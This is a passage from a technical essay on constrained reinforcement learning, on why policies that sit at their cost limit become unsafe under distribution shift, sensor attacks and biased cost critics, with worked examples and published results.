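where k sets the strength. Below the limit the penalty is negative, which makes it a bonus. The bonus grows with the margin but levels off at kα, so that a very cautious policy gains little from becoming more cautious.

The policy stops where using more of the budget would lose as much bonus as it gains in reward. In the warehouse this leaves a margin of α ln(k/50), if k is at least 50 and the result is no more than 0.03. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, the margin is about 0.007, and the robot takes the fast route on 29% of trips and earns 7.15. The optimum of the original constrained problem has no margin, so this contradicts the same paper's theorem that the method also solves that problem whenever k is at least as large as the multiplier. A bonus for unused budget generally moves the optimum inside the limit, which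 is useful if the designer wants a margin.

The experiments fit this account. Hazra and colleagues found that, at a limit of 25, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised reward on the HalfCheetah and Humanoid tasks but caused frequent violations. Raising α above 0.5 did little more for safety.

A penalty designed to keep a policy within the limit can still fail. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below, so in theory the policy should always stop short of the limit. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, IPO ended over the limit on eight of nine tasks. Both they and Stooke and colleagues note that IPO needs a starting policy that is already within the limit, which an untrained policy may not be. By contrast, EPO, which uses a learned penalty, ended with costs between 10.9 and 19.2 on the five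 locomotion tasks, but close to 25 on the four navigation tasks.

### How benchmarks score a margin

The usual scoring rules give no credit for unused budget. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, follow a common protocol for policies trained on fixed datasets. They divide each policy's cost by the limit, count the policy as safe if the result is at most 1, and highlight the safe policy with the highest reward.

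On their CarRun task, with a cost limit of 5, this rule ranks a method called CDT first, with a normalised reward of 0.99 and a normalised cost of 0.90. Their own method, O3SRL, had a reward of 0.96 and a cost of 0.02. In the original units, O3SRL was 4.9 below the limit and CDT was only 0.5 below it, but the ranking depends only on the 0.03 difference in reward. CDT's cost also had a standard deviation of 0.34 across three training runs, so another run could easily have gone over the limit.

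Belouadah and colleagues likewise highlight the highest reward among methods that keep the limit, so a small difference in cost can determine which method is highlighted. On Ant, CPPO-PID had a higher reward than PPO-Lag, but its cost of 25.3 exceeded the limit of 25 and ruled it out, even though the reported uncertainty of 0.4 extends below the limit.

Fan and colleagues' main diagnostic is the absolute difference between measured cost and the limit. Smaller values count as better, so with a limit of 25, a cost of 26 scores the same as a cost of 24. This measure would rank CPPO-PID first among the PointGoal results in the table, despite its very low reward. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not a general substitute for reward.

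Some measures indirectly favour policies that leave a margin below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues count how often a method's average cost exceeds the limit after the first 30% of training, and the SteinGate tests count the share of late episodes that stay within the limit. Costs fluctuate, so a policy with a margin will usually do better on both measures. But a researcher who tunes a method for reward among safe policies has a reason to use up the margin, because a policy that moves from a cost of 10 to 24 for a slightly higher reward ranks higher.

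## Does a policy at its limit stay within it when the environment changes?

A policy with no cost margin breaks its limit whenever a change in the environment raises its expected cost, even slightly. How far it exceeds the limit depends on the change and on how the policy behaves.

Suppose water on the warehouse floor lengthens the robot's braking distance. The fast route now causes 0.14 collisions per trip instead of 0.10, while the slow route still causes 0.02. Nobody retrains the robot, so it still takes the fast route on 37.5% of trips. Its expected number of collisions per trip is

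0.375 × 0.14 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.065

which is 30% over the limit of 0.05. The robot still earns 7.5 per trip, so anyone who watches only its earnings will miss the problem.

A more cautious robot has a larger margin below the limit, and a wet floor adds fewer collisions to its average trip. If it takes the fast route on 25% of trips, it causes 0.04 collisions per trip on a dry floor, which leaves a margin of 0.01. The wet floor adds 0.04 collisions to each fast trip, or 0.01 to the average trip, so this robot ends exactly at the limit. Its margin of 0.01 is enough, even though the same floor adds 0.015 collisions per trip under the optimal policy.

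Caution about one danger can increase exposure to another, though. Suppose the floor stays dry but staff start walking along the slow route, which raises that route's collision rate from 0.02 to 0.05. The optimal policy's collisions per trip rise by about 0.019, and the cautious policy's rise by 0.0225 because it takes the slow route more often. The cautious policy still has fewer collisions overall (0.0625 per trip against 0.069), but its margin below the limit was less than half the size of the rise.

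### A bound on the change in cost

Calculating these figures requires knowing the new collision rates. With less information, one can still put an upper bound on how much a policy's expected cost can change.

Let P be the dynamics in training and P′ the dynamics in use. For a given state and action, their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. Suppose this distance is at most ε for every state and action, and each step has a cost between 0 and C. Let V(s) be the policy's expected discounted future cost from state s under P, with discount factor γ. Then V(s) lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ).

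The derivation replaces the old dynamics with the new ones one step at a time:

1. Let J_k be the expected cost if the first k moves follow P′ and all later moves follow P. Then J₀ is the cost in training, and J_k approaches the cost in use as k grows.
2. J_k and J_{k+1} differ only in the dynamics of one move. After it, the agent continues under the old dynamics, so its future cost is V of the state it reaches, discounted by γᵏ⁺¹.
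3. Changing the dynamics of that move shifts at most ε of the probability from some next states to others. In the worst case it moves from states where V is zero to states where V is C/(1 − γ), so the average of V changes by at most εC/(1 − γ).
4. Adding up the factors γᵏ⁺¹ over all moves gives γ/(1 − γ). So

|cost in use − cost in training| ≤ γεC/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and C = 1, the bound is 9.9. If the limit on discounted cost is 25, a change that affects one move in a thousand could therefore push a policy at the limit 40% over it. A policy whose discounted cost is at least 9.9 below the limit is certain to stay within it under any change of this size.

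The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the change can affect every move and each effect can last for the rest of the run. A change in the starting situations acts only once, so shifting a share ε of the starting probability changes the cost by at most εC/(1 − γ), or 0.1 with the same numbers.

The bound is much weaker for undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps, which is what the usual benchmark limit of 25 applies to. For an episode of T steps, the same argument gives a bound of εCT(T − 1)/2, which is 499.5 when T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and C = 1. Doubling the episode's length roughly quadruples the bound.

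### Why most changes do less

A robot can come close to the worst case if a rare event has permanent consequences. Suppose a robot never touches anything in training. In use, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of getting permanently wedged against a shelf, which incurs a cost of 1 per step from then on. Its expected discounted cost rises from 0 to 9.0, close to the bound of 9.9.

Most accidents are shorter. If the robot instead scrapes the shelf for five steps and drives on, the same chance of an accident adds only about 0.5 to its cost. If accidents can happen only in narrow aisles, where it spends a tenth of its time, they add about 0.05. Some changes also reduce the cost in one place while raising it in another, and the bound doesn't account for this cancellation.

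Total variation distance can also be large when the physical change is small. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly heavier robot might end each step a millimetre from where it would have been. The old and new dynamics then always lead to different states, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, however small the displacement. The bound becomes 9,900, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

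The second step of the derivation depends on how much V differs between the states the robot might reach. Moving the robot a millimetre makes almost no difference to its future cost when the nearest pillar is two metres away, but can make a large difference when the robot is about to brush past one. The state margin therefore affects how much a change in the environment raises the cost, while the cost margin determines how large a rise is possible before the policy violates the constraint.

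### Early tests with altered robots

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet studied how a mismatch between training and use affects an agent's ability to keep its constraints. They ran a fixed policy, trained by a constrained algorithm, on altered versions of three simulated machines: a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Their test suite includes a longer or heavier pole, different damping of the cart's movement, and a longer torso or thigh for the walker. They propose training policies in a way that takes such changes into account.

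They measure violations by the overshoot,

overshoot = max(0, J_c(π) − d)

which is zero for every policy within the limit. This suits a comparison of violations, but it hides how much margin a policy had beforehand. A policy whose cost rises from 5 to 24 under a limit of 25 has the same overshoot before and after, while one whose cost rises from 25 to 27 has an overshoot of 2. To find out whether margin protects a policy, one needs the costs themselves, both before and after the change.

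### Policies for diabetes on new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran the most detailed test of changed dynamics covered here. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they trained policies to help simulated patients manage diabetes, a disease in which the body can't regulate its blood glucose properly. Food raises glucose and insulin lowers it. Too little glucose can be dangerous within minutes or hours, while long periods of high glucose damage the body.

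Every five minutes the policy can recommend a dose of insulin, some food, both or neither. The simulator has its own safety rules. For example, it rejects insulin when the sensor measures less than 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and it allows at most eight doses a day. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb food. The policy can observe these traits only through their effects on glucose.

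The patients come in three age groups (children, adolescents and adults), and the simulator covers three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. For each of the nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one patient and tested it on nine others without retraining. They repeated this with eight algorithms and three random seeds.

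Three of the eight algorithms, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO, penalize cost. CPO and FOCOPS solve a constrained problem at each update, while CUP and PCPO first improve reward and then correct the policy to reduce violations. The eighth is CRPO.

The results use two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is close to zero when glucose is about 112 mg/dL and rises on either side, to about 7.7 at both ends of the range. The reported index is an average over time. Kwon and colleagues give more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5 as examples of acceptable safety.

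| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
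| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but all seven missed both on new patients. For PPO-Lag, the time outside the safe range rose from about 3.5 to 6 hours a day.

PCPO is the exception, because its results barely changed. It kept even the training patients in range only 37% of the time, which Kwon and colleagues call a training failure. A small difference between training and test results is therefore not evidence of safety by itself.

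Low glucose was more common than high glucose under most of the other algorithms, even though the training cost penalises low glucose more heavily. Among new type 1 patients, for example, PPO-Lag had a frequency of 13.3% for events below 70 mg/dL and 2.0% for events above 180 mg/dL.

The drop may be smaller than the table shows. In the same paper's breakdown by condition, PPO-Lag's time in range on new patients is 78.7%, 80.1% and 77.6%. These average 78.8%, which would make the drop 6.5 percentage points instead of 10.1. Averaging the breakdown also shrinks the drops for the other six algorithms that trained successfully, by 0.2 to 3.7 points. Even with these figures, all seven algorithms miss both targets on new patients.

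Longer episodes are an unlikely explanation, because Kwon and colleagues used seven-day episodes to measure performance on both the training patients and the test patients. Training episodes lasted one day, so small errors could have built up over the longer episodes, but this could have happened in both groups.

In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues let patients accept only some of the recommendations, which made results somewhat worse. They report results with a shield that discourages risky recommendations, along with the improvement due to the shield, and subtracting that improvement gives the results without it. Without the shield, PPO-Lag's time in range was 78.8% when patients accepted every recommendation, 76.5% when they accepted three-quarters, and 75.8% when they accepted half. Ignoring half of the recommendations lowered time in range by 3 points, less than changing the patient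 did on either set of figures.

### Did these policies break the limit they had in training?

The diabetes results show that policies became less safe, but don't show whether they exceeded their cost limit. The limit in training was 100 per episode, on a cost that combines penalties for low, high and quickly changing glucose. For the tests, Kwon and colleagues report clinical measures instead of this cost. They found that policies with lower costs tended to have lower risk indices, so cost probably rose on new patients too, but it could have stayed below 100.

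The cost formula suggests that the limit was much looser than the clinical targets. A steady level of 60 mg/dL, which counts as low glucose, has a cost of about 0.5 per five-minute step. If each step's cost depends only on the current reading, a limit of 100 would allow nearly 16 hours a day at that level. More severe lows have much higher costs, so this calculation doesn't show how close the trained policies came to the limit.

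The training curves also don't show whether policies closer to the limit did worse on new patients. They average cost over seeds and age groups, so an average just below 100 could combine a policy well inside the limit with one over it. Answering the question would require each policy's cost on its training patient.

In the clinical results, the algorithms that did best on the training patients generally lost the most on new ones. CUP and FOCOPS started with the highest times in range and lost about 12 and 13 points, while RCPO and TRPO-Lag started with the lowest of the seven and lost 9 and 8. On new patients, all seven finished within 4 points of one another. This is what one would expect if the better algorithms had partly overfitted to the peculiarities of one patient.

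Training an agent on a single patient seems more likely to teach it that patient's particular traits than general dynamics, because nothing in the training shows which traits are unusual. Kwon and colleagues argue the opposite, that single-patient training keeps the agent from memorising a variety of physiological traits and forces it to learn more general dynamics. Their better justification is that the set-up is realistic, because data on each patient are scarce in practice.

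New patients may simply have been harder to treat. The usual check would be to train a policy on each of them, but this study trained policies only on the original patients. For type 2 patients with pumps, there is some evidence against this explanation, because CPO with the shield kept new patients in range 95% of the time.

### Attacks through the sensors

Errors in a robot's sensors can make its policy unsafe even if its surroundings stay the same. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2022 by altering what trained policies observed, without changing the robots' true positions or the physics.

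Their theory gives an upper bound on the cost. Let δ be the largest possible observation error, and let L measure how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. More exactly, an error of size δ changes these probabilities by at most Lδ in total variation. Let p be the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state in the next step. If the policy keeps the limit d without errors, then its cost with errors is at most

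d + 2LδC × (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLδ/(1 − γ)²) × (p + γ/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and Lδ = 0.001, the bound is about d + 28. It is smaller for a smoother policy, which has a smaller L. The proof limits how far the cost can rise above the policy's own cost, so a cost margin of 5 lowers the bound by 5.

Liu and colleagues interpret the p in this formula as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. That conclusion is sensible, but the formula gives it little support, because at γ = 0.99 the last bracket is 99 if p is zero and 100 if p is one, so distance hardly affects the result. The bound is also loose, since the step-by-step argument for changed dynamics also works for changed actions and gives an increase of at most LδC/(1 − γ)², or 10 with the same numbers.

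Liu and colleagues trained policies with PPO and a PID-controlled multiplier on six tasks. In the Run tasks, a simulated car, drone or four-legged "ant" earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed threshold. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for following a circle but must stay in a region narrower than the circle.

The cost-maximising and reward-maximising attacks did the most damage. At every step, the cost-maximising attack searches the permitted range of errors for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest future cost, as predicted by a cost critic. The reward-maximising attack does the same with predicted reward.

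An attack may try to increase the robot's reward because, in a tempting problem, only policies that break the limit earn more than an optimal policy. False observations that increase an optimal policy's reward must therefore also take it over the limit. An attack that keeps reward high is also harder to notice, since a fall in reward might alert an operator.

The table shows the cost of ordinarily trained policies in each condition, with the reward in brackets. Each entry in the observation could change by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two robots. The figures are averages over five training seeds, with 50 episodes per seed.

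| Task | No errors | Cost-maximising attack | Reward-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 (561) | 184 (625) | 184 (625) |
| Drone-Run | 0 (346) | 79 (340) | 79 (359) |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 (703) | 66 (693) | 121 (714) |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 (447) | 39 (248) | 89 (296) |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 (707) | 24 (153) | 20 (122) |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 (187) | 67 (186) | 81 (232) |

On Car-Run, the cost rose from 0.16 to 184 and the reward rose by 11%. The reward-maximising attack increased reward on four of the six tasks but sharply reduced it on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle. The attack chooses each observation using a critic's prediction for the unattacked policy, so a series of choices that each have a high predicted reward can still produce a run with low reward.

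Liu and colleagues found the same vulnerability in three other constrained algorithms. The costs measured under these attacks are better read as a worst case than as a forecast, because the attacker needs access to the policy and its critics and chooses the most harmful error at every step. A dirty sensor is unlikely to produce that sequence by chance. Errors of the same size usually do less harm if nobody chooses them for their effect on cost. An attacker who looked instead for the errors that most change the policy's actions in risky situations raised the Car-Run cost only to 3.7.

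### Was the missing margin to blame?

Liu and colleagues designed the cost-maximising attack after proving that an optimal policy in a tempting problem sits at the limit. But they describe the policies they attacked as having nearly zero violation costs without errors. The Car-Run policy's cost was 0.16, so unless the limit was also close to zero, that policy had used little of its budget.

A larger cost margin couldn't have kept the policy within its limit during the attack either. Costs can't be negative, so a policy's margin can't exceed the limit itself. A cost increase of 184 therefore puts any policy over any limit below 184, even if its cost was zero before the attack.

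The state margin is a more plausible explanation. The car earns reward for speed and incurs no cost until it passes a speed threshold, so training encourages it to drive just below that threshold. A false observation that makes the car slightly faster can then put it over the threshold for much of the run. Its 11% higher reward fits this explanation. So does the standard deviation of its cost under attack, which was only 0.7, because a car that crossed the threshold only occasionally would probably have had more varied costs.

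Other policies for the same task also suggest that cost margin was not decisive. Liu and colleagues trained six more versions of the Car-Run policy, using various methods that expose the policy to observation errors during training. All six had zero cost without errors, and so the same cost margin, but their average costs under the cost-maximising attack ranged from 0 to 184.

The two safest versions earned the least before the attack, about 500 compared with 561 for the original policy. They may have driven more slowly and so kept a larger state margin. But speed doesn't fully explain the differences in safety, because two versions that earned similar amounts without errors, 557 and 552, had costs of 184 and 3.3 under attack. The version with the lower cost had learned to choose similar actions for true and false observations, which corresponds to a small L in the bound. A policy can thus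 be close to a danger and still be fairly safe if small errors don't change what it does.

On this evidence, three different weaknesses can make a policy unsafe after a change:

| Weakness | Example | What a larger cost margin does |
|---|---|---|
| Little unused budget | Warehouse robot on a wet floor | Absorbs a small rise in cost |
| Small distance from danger | Car driving just below a speed threshold | Little, if cost is already zero |
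| Behaviour fitted to the training conditions | Insulin policy trained on one patient | Helps only if the rise in cost is small |

A policy can both have a small state margin and be overfitted. For example, a policy that has learned one patient's responses very precisely may let glucose fall close to 70 mg/dL because that patient always recovers in time. If the next patient's glucose then falls too low, it is a result of both problems.

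Separating these causes would require an experiment in which only the training limit differs. If the real limit is 25, researchers could use the same algorithm to train policies with limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, with several seeds for each, and then test every policy in the same altered environments. They would also need to record how far above or below its limit each policy was in training, because trained policies don't always end at the limit they were given.

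Comparing the policies' costs before and after the change would then distinguish the explanations. If all the costs rise by about the same amount, and policies trained with stricter limits exceed 25 less often, the cost margin explains the difference. If stricter limits also make the rise smaller, the policies have probably become less exposed to the change as well, like the warehouse robot that takes fewer fast trips. If the costs rise equally and every policy goes far over 25, a stricter limit is not enough. Training in more varied environments could then show whether overfitting is the cause.

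The comparisons in the two main studies can't separate the causes in this way. Kwon and colleagues used a limit of 100 for all eight algorithms, so differences in the results reflect the algorithms. Liu and colleagues compared versions that had the same base algorithm settings but handled observation errors differently.

Such an experiment would also need many test runs if the changes are small. Assuming at most one collision per trip, a researcher would need about 3,800 trips on a dry floor and another 3,800 on a wet one to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the optimal warehouse robot's collision rate at the usual 5% significance level.

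## What happens when the risk estimate is wrong?

For a fixed policy, underestimating its risk has the same effect as a worsened environment. The wet warehouse floor took the optimal policy over its limit by raising the fast route's collisions per trip from 0.10 to 0.14. Suppose instead that the floor was dry and the fast route had always caused 0.14 collisions per trip, but the designer's tests happened to give 0.10. The designer would again send the robot down the fast route on 37.5% of trips, and the robot would again average 0.065 collisions per trip across both routes.

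The two effects add up. If b is the amount by which the designer underestimated the cost in training, and Δ is the rise in cost between training and use, then

cost in use = estimated cost + b + Δ

If the risk estimate is too low by b and a change in conditions raises the risk by Δ, the policy stays within its limit only if its estimated margin is at least b + Δ. An estimated margin of 0.01 is enough for an underestimate of 0.01 or a rise of 0.01, but not both.

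Errors in the risk estimate exist before the designer chooses a policy, and they influence the choice because a policy is more likely to pass a safety test if the test underestimates its risk. Changes in conditions, such as a floor getting wet, happen regardless of which policy the designer chose.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

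This disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because errors then change the ranking less often. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of their figures for this effect in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but the pattern remained.

Applied to a constraint, the curse can make unsafe policies look safe. Suppose a designer has twenty candidate policies that all have a true cost of 28, against a limit of 25. The designer runs each one for 100 test episodes and averages the costs. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, each average has a standard error of 3. A policy passes if its average comes out at least one standard error too low, which has a probability of 16%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one policy passes is

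1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%

On average, about three of the twenty pass, and their mean measured cost is 23.4. They appear to be 1.6 under the limit, but each is actually 3 over it.

The errors may not be independent. If the designer tests all twenty policies on the same layouts, and some layouts are hard for every policy, the errors will be partly correlated and the probability that at least one policy passes will be somewhere between 16% and 97%. Running more episodes per policy also lowers this probability, to 37% with four times as many and about 3% with nine times as many.

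The designer can also choose one policy and test it again on new episodes. It has only a 16% chance of passing the second test, because the designer didn't use those episodes to select it. But if the designer retests every policy that passed and accepts any that passes twice, the curse applies again, and the chance of accepting an unsafe policy is about 40%.

According to the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method moves each estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when measurement error is large compared with the real differences. The twenty measured costs would typically have a standard deviation of about 3, which is what error alone would produce. The analysis would therefore move all of them most of the way to 28, and probably none would pass.

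Choosing by reward makes the problem worse. Suppose ten of the policies have a true cost of 22, while the other ten earn slightly more reward but have a true cost of 28, which is over the limit. A designer who takes the highest-reward policy that passes will choose an unsafe one if any of the second ten passes, which has a probability of 82%. In a tempting problem, the policies with the highest rewards are always over the limit, so a designer who ranks candidates by reward will tend to pick ones that passed by mistake.

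Training involves the same kind of selection, but without an explicit list of candidates. Each update changes the policy in a direction that is better according to the estimates, so errors in the estimates affect that direction.

### An exact result for convex problems

For one class of problems, mathematicians know exactly how much optimisation can exploit the gaps in a sample. In scenario optimisation, a designer samples N situations and chooses the best decision that is acceptable in all of them. That decision usually still has some chance of being unacceptable in a new situation from the same source, and this chance is called its violation probability.

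For a convex problem with n decision variables, Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that the probability of a violation probability above ε is at most

the sum over i from 0 to n − 1 of (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

To get the expected violation probability, one integrates this bound over ε from 0 to 1. Each of the n terms contributes 1/(N + 1), so

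expected violation probability ≤ n/(N + 1)

A short argument gives the same result:

1. Add the new situation to the sample, making N + 1 in total.
2. The decision based on the first N is unacceptable in the new situation only if leaving the new situation out changes the best decision.
3. In a convex problem with n variables, at most n of the N + 1 situations have this property.
4. The new situation is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, so the probability is at most n/(N + 1).

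Suppose a designer has recorded 99 encounters between the warehouse robot and pedestrians, and sets the robot's top speed to the highest value at which it would have stopped in time in all 99. Because the designer tunes only one variable, the chance of failing to stop in the next encounter averages 1/100. With ten variables, that average could be as high as 10%, even though the robot would still have a perfect record in the sample.

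The bound is an equality if exactly n situations determine the solution, as the single tightest encounter does here. It can also be quite tight in larger samples. In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, a designer sets three variables to draw the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points. The strip contains at least 99% of the underlying distribution with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, whereas the previous bound gave no usable answer.

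The theorem holds only if the samples are independent and come from the distribution that will apply in use, and the designer solves the sampled problem exactly. For each situation, the acceptable decisions must also form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two acceptable decisions is also acceptable.

Deep reinforcement learning doesn't meet these conditions. One network may steer safely left around a pillar and another safely right, but a network with the average of their weights may drive straight into it. The states a robot encounters also depend on its policy, so the training data are not an independent sample of the conditions it will meet. A designer could avoid this by sampling whole layouts in advance, but training still wouldn't find the exact optimum.

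The number of variables is a further obstacle. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses a fairly small policy network, with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 weights. Even if the theorem applied, keeping n/(N + 1) below 1% would take more than 6.5 million sampled situations. Large networks often do much better on new data than their number of weights would imply, but this theorem can't guarantee that they will.

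### How a cost critic comes to underestimate cost

Many algorithms evaluate actions using a cost critic's predictions instead of testing whole policies. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, training shifts it towards actions with low predicted costs, which tend to be the ones whose costs the critic underestimates.

Suppose ten actions all lead to a future cost of 10, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest prediction averages about 6.9. A policy that chooses this action appears to have cut its cost by 3.1, but the actual cost is still 10.

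The error then spreads, because a critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for an action is the immediate cost plus γ times the predicted cost of the next state and action. If choosing the lowest prediction adds an error of b at every step, the total error B satisfies

B = γ(B + b), so B = γb/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step grows to 9.9 if it persists everywhere, but new data usually correct some of these errors.

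Wu and colleagues point out that errors in predicted cost do more harm than errors in predicted reward. A reward critic can be far off and still be useful, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. The predicted cost itself has to be accurate, because the algorithm compares it with the limit. If an algorithm adjusts its multiplier using the critic's predictions and the critic underestimates the cost by 5, the policy settles 5 over the limit. Learned cost functions, including the harm models that developers use to train language models, have a similar weakness.

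The problem is most severe in off-policy training, which reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. This needs far fewer new episodes than on-policy training, which uses only the current policy's data, but the critic must predict the costs of behaviour that the data cover less well. Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, an off-policy Lagrangian method, on two tasks and compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. They found that the critic severely underestimated costs and the policy frequently violated the limit.

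On-policy methods can also underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' cost estimates in CPO and PID-Lagrangian training with true costs measured over 1,000 episodes. Both methods' critics consistently underestimated cost in several environments.

Gao and colleagues call this a key cause of violations during training. The measurements alone don't prove that, because these methods can also exceed the limit for other reasons, such as a multiplier that adjusts too slowly. If an on-policy method adjusts its multiplier using measured episode costs, a biased critic affects the choice of actions but doesn't directly change the value where the multiplier settles.

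### Pessimistic cost estimates

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to replace the predicted cost with an upper confidence bound. They train several critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and use

pessimistic cost = mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

If four critics predict 20, 22, 24 and 26, the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is 2.2. With k = 0.5 the pessimistic cost is 24.1, which is within a limit of 25. With k = 2 it is 27.5, so the algorithm would make the policy more cautious.

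Their full method, CAL, adds a quadratic penalty that damps oscillations near the limit. They tested it on Safety Gym tasks and on locomotion tasks with a speed constraint, with six training runs per task. CAL outperformed three other off-policy methods when data were scarce, and matched the reward of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples. None of the on-policy methods stayed within the limit on every task.

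The experiments also varied k. Setting it to zero removed the pessimism and caused many more violations, and on two tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Larger values generally lowered the cost, but values that were too large also lowered the reward. These results are good evidence that the pessimistic term makes policies safer, although a stricter limit might have a similar effect. On PointButton2, a task with rare costs, even the pessimistic estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

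Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The policy tries to maximise their total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The platform could update the policy only once a week, so mistakes lasted a week. In the fourth week, total payments under CAL were more than twice those under the next-best method. CAL missed targets at a rate of 17.3% that week, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods, so its pessimism reduced violations but left many.

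The margin that this kind of pessimism creates is temporary. As CAL collects more data near its current policy, its critics' cost estimates converge, the pessimistic cost approaches the true cost, and training costs move closer to the limit. This is what a designer wants if estimation error is the only concern. But the margin gives little protection against a change in the environment, because the critics' estimates can match perfectly for a dry floor even when the critics have no information about a wet one.

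### Later methods

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar states. The extra cost rises if the critic has been underestimating costs and falls if it has been overestimating them. They report far fewer violations than with existing methods, with similar reward. The extra cost also discourages the agent from approaching the stored states, which may increase the state margin, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm the critic's bias did by itself.

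*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses critics that predict a range of possible costs instead of one average. Its method, COX-Q, pools the predictions of several critics and discards the lowest ones, which raises the cost estimate. On four locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 5, the resulting policies had test costs close to zero.

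Discarding predictions worked less well on navigation tasks, where both costs and goal rewards are rare. For these tasks, Li and colleagues kept all the predictions and averaged the worst predicted outcomes instead. COX-Q still underestimated costs early in training and exceeded the limit of 10, but the bias later shrank to about zero and the cost fell below the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimating them is a bigger obstacle than how the agent explores.

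They also tested driving in simulated traffic. Each collision, road departure or serious traffic violation had a cost of 10, and the limit was 0.01. Ignoring discounting, that allows one such event in 1,000 runs. The table shows the number of unsafe events in 2,000 test runs, with the number of timeouts in brackets. CPPO-PID is the only on-policy method.

| Scenario | CPPO-PID | SAC-Lag | CAL | TQC-ORAC | COX-Q |
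|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 430 (0) | 196 (2) | 193 (1) | 100 (887) | 103 (0) |
| Intersection | 214 (0) | 53 (0) | 24 (1) | 19 (12) | 14 (0) |
| T-junction | 289 (0) | 81 (0) | 36 (17) | 33 (86) | 21 (5) |

Every method went well over the two events the limit allowed. Li and colleagues set the limit close to zero to minimize accidents, and they note that other cars in the overtaking scenario changed lanes instantly and without warning. TQC-ORAC and COX-Q use the same type of critic and differ mainly in how they explore, so TQC-ORAC's 887 unfinished runs show that pessimistic critics are not the only cause of excessive caution. Each method was trained only once, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

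A group of critics can also give similar estimates that are all wrong. Li and colleagues warn that their critics' estimates may be too similar in unfamiliar situations because the critics learn from similar signals. Suppose an accident happens on one trip in 1,000. A robot trained on 500 trips has a 61% chance of never having had one. If it hasn't, all its critics may predict zero cost. The standard deviation of their predictions would then be zero, so no value of k would make the estimate more cautious. A simple statistical test on 500 trips without an accident would not rule out a rate as high as 6 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level.

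*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution to a learned model of the environment's dynamics. The data usually leave many models plausible, so the algorithm draws several at random and requires the policy to stay within a slightly tightened limit in every one. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real environment, the tightening covers the difference and the policy is safe in the real environment.

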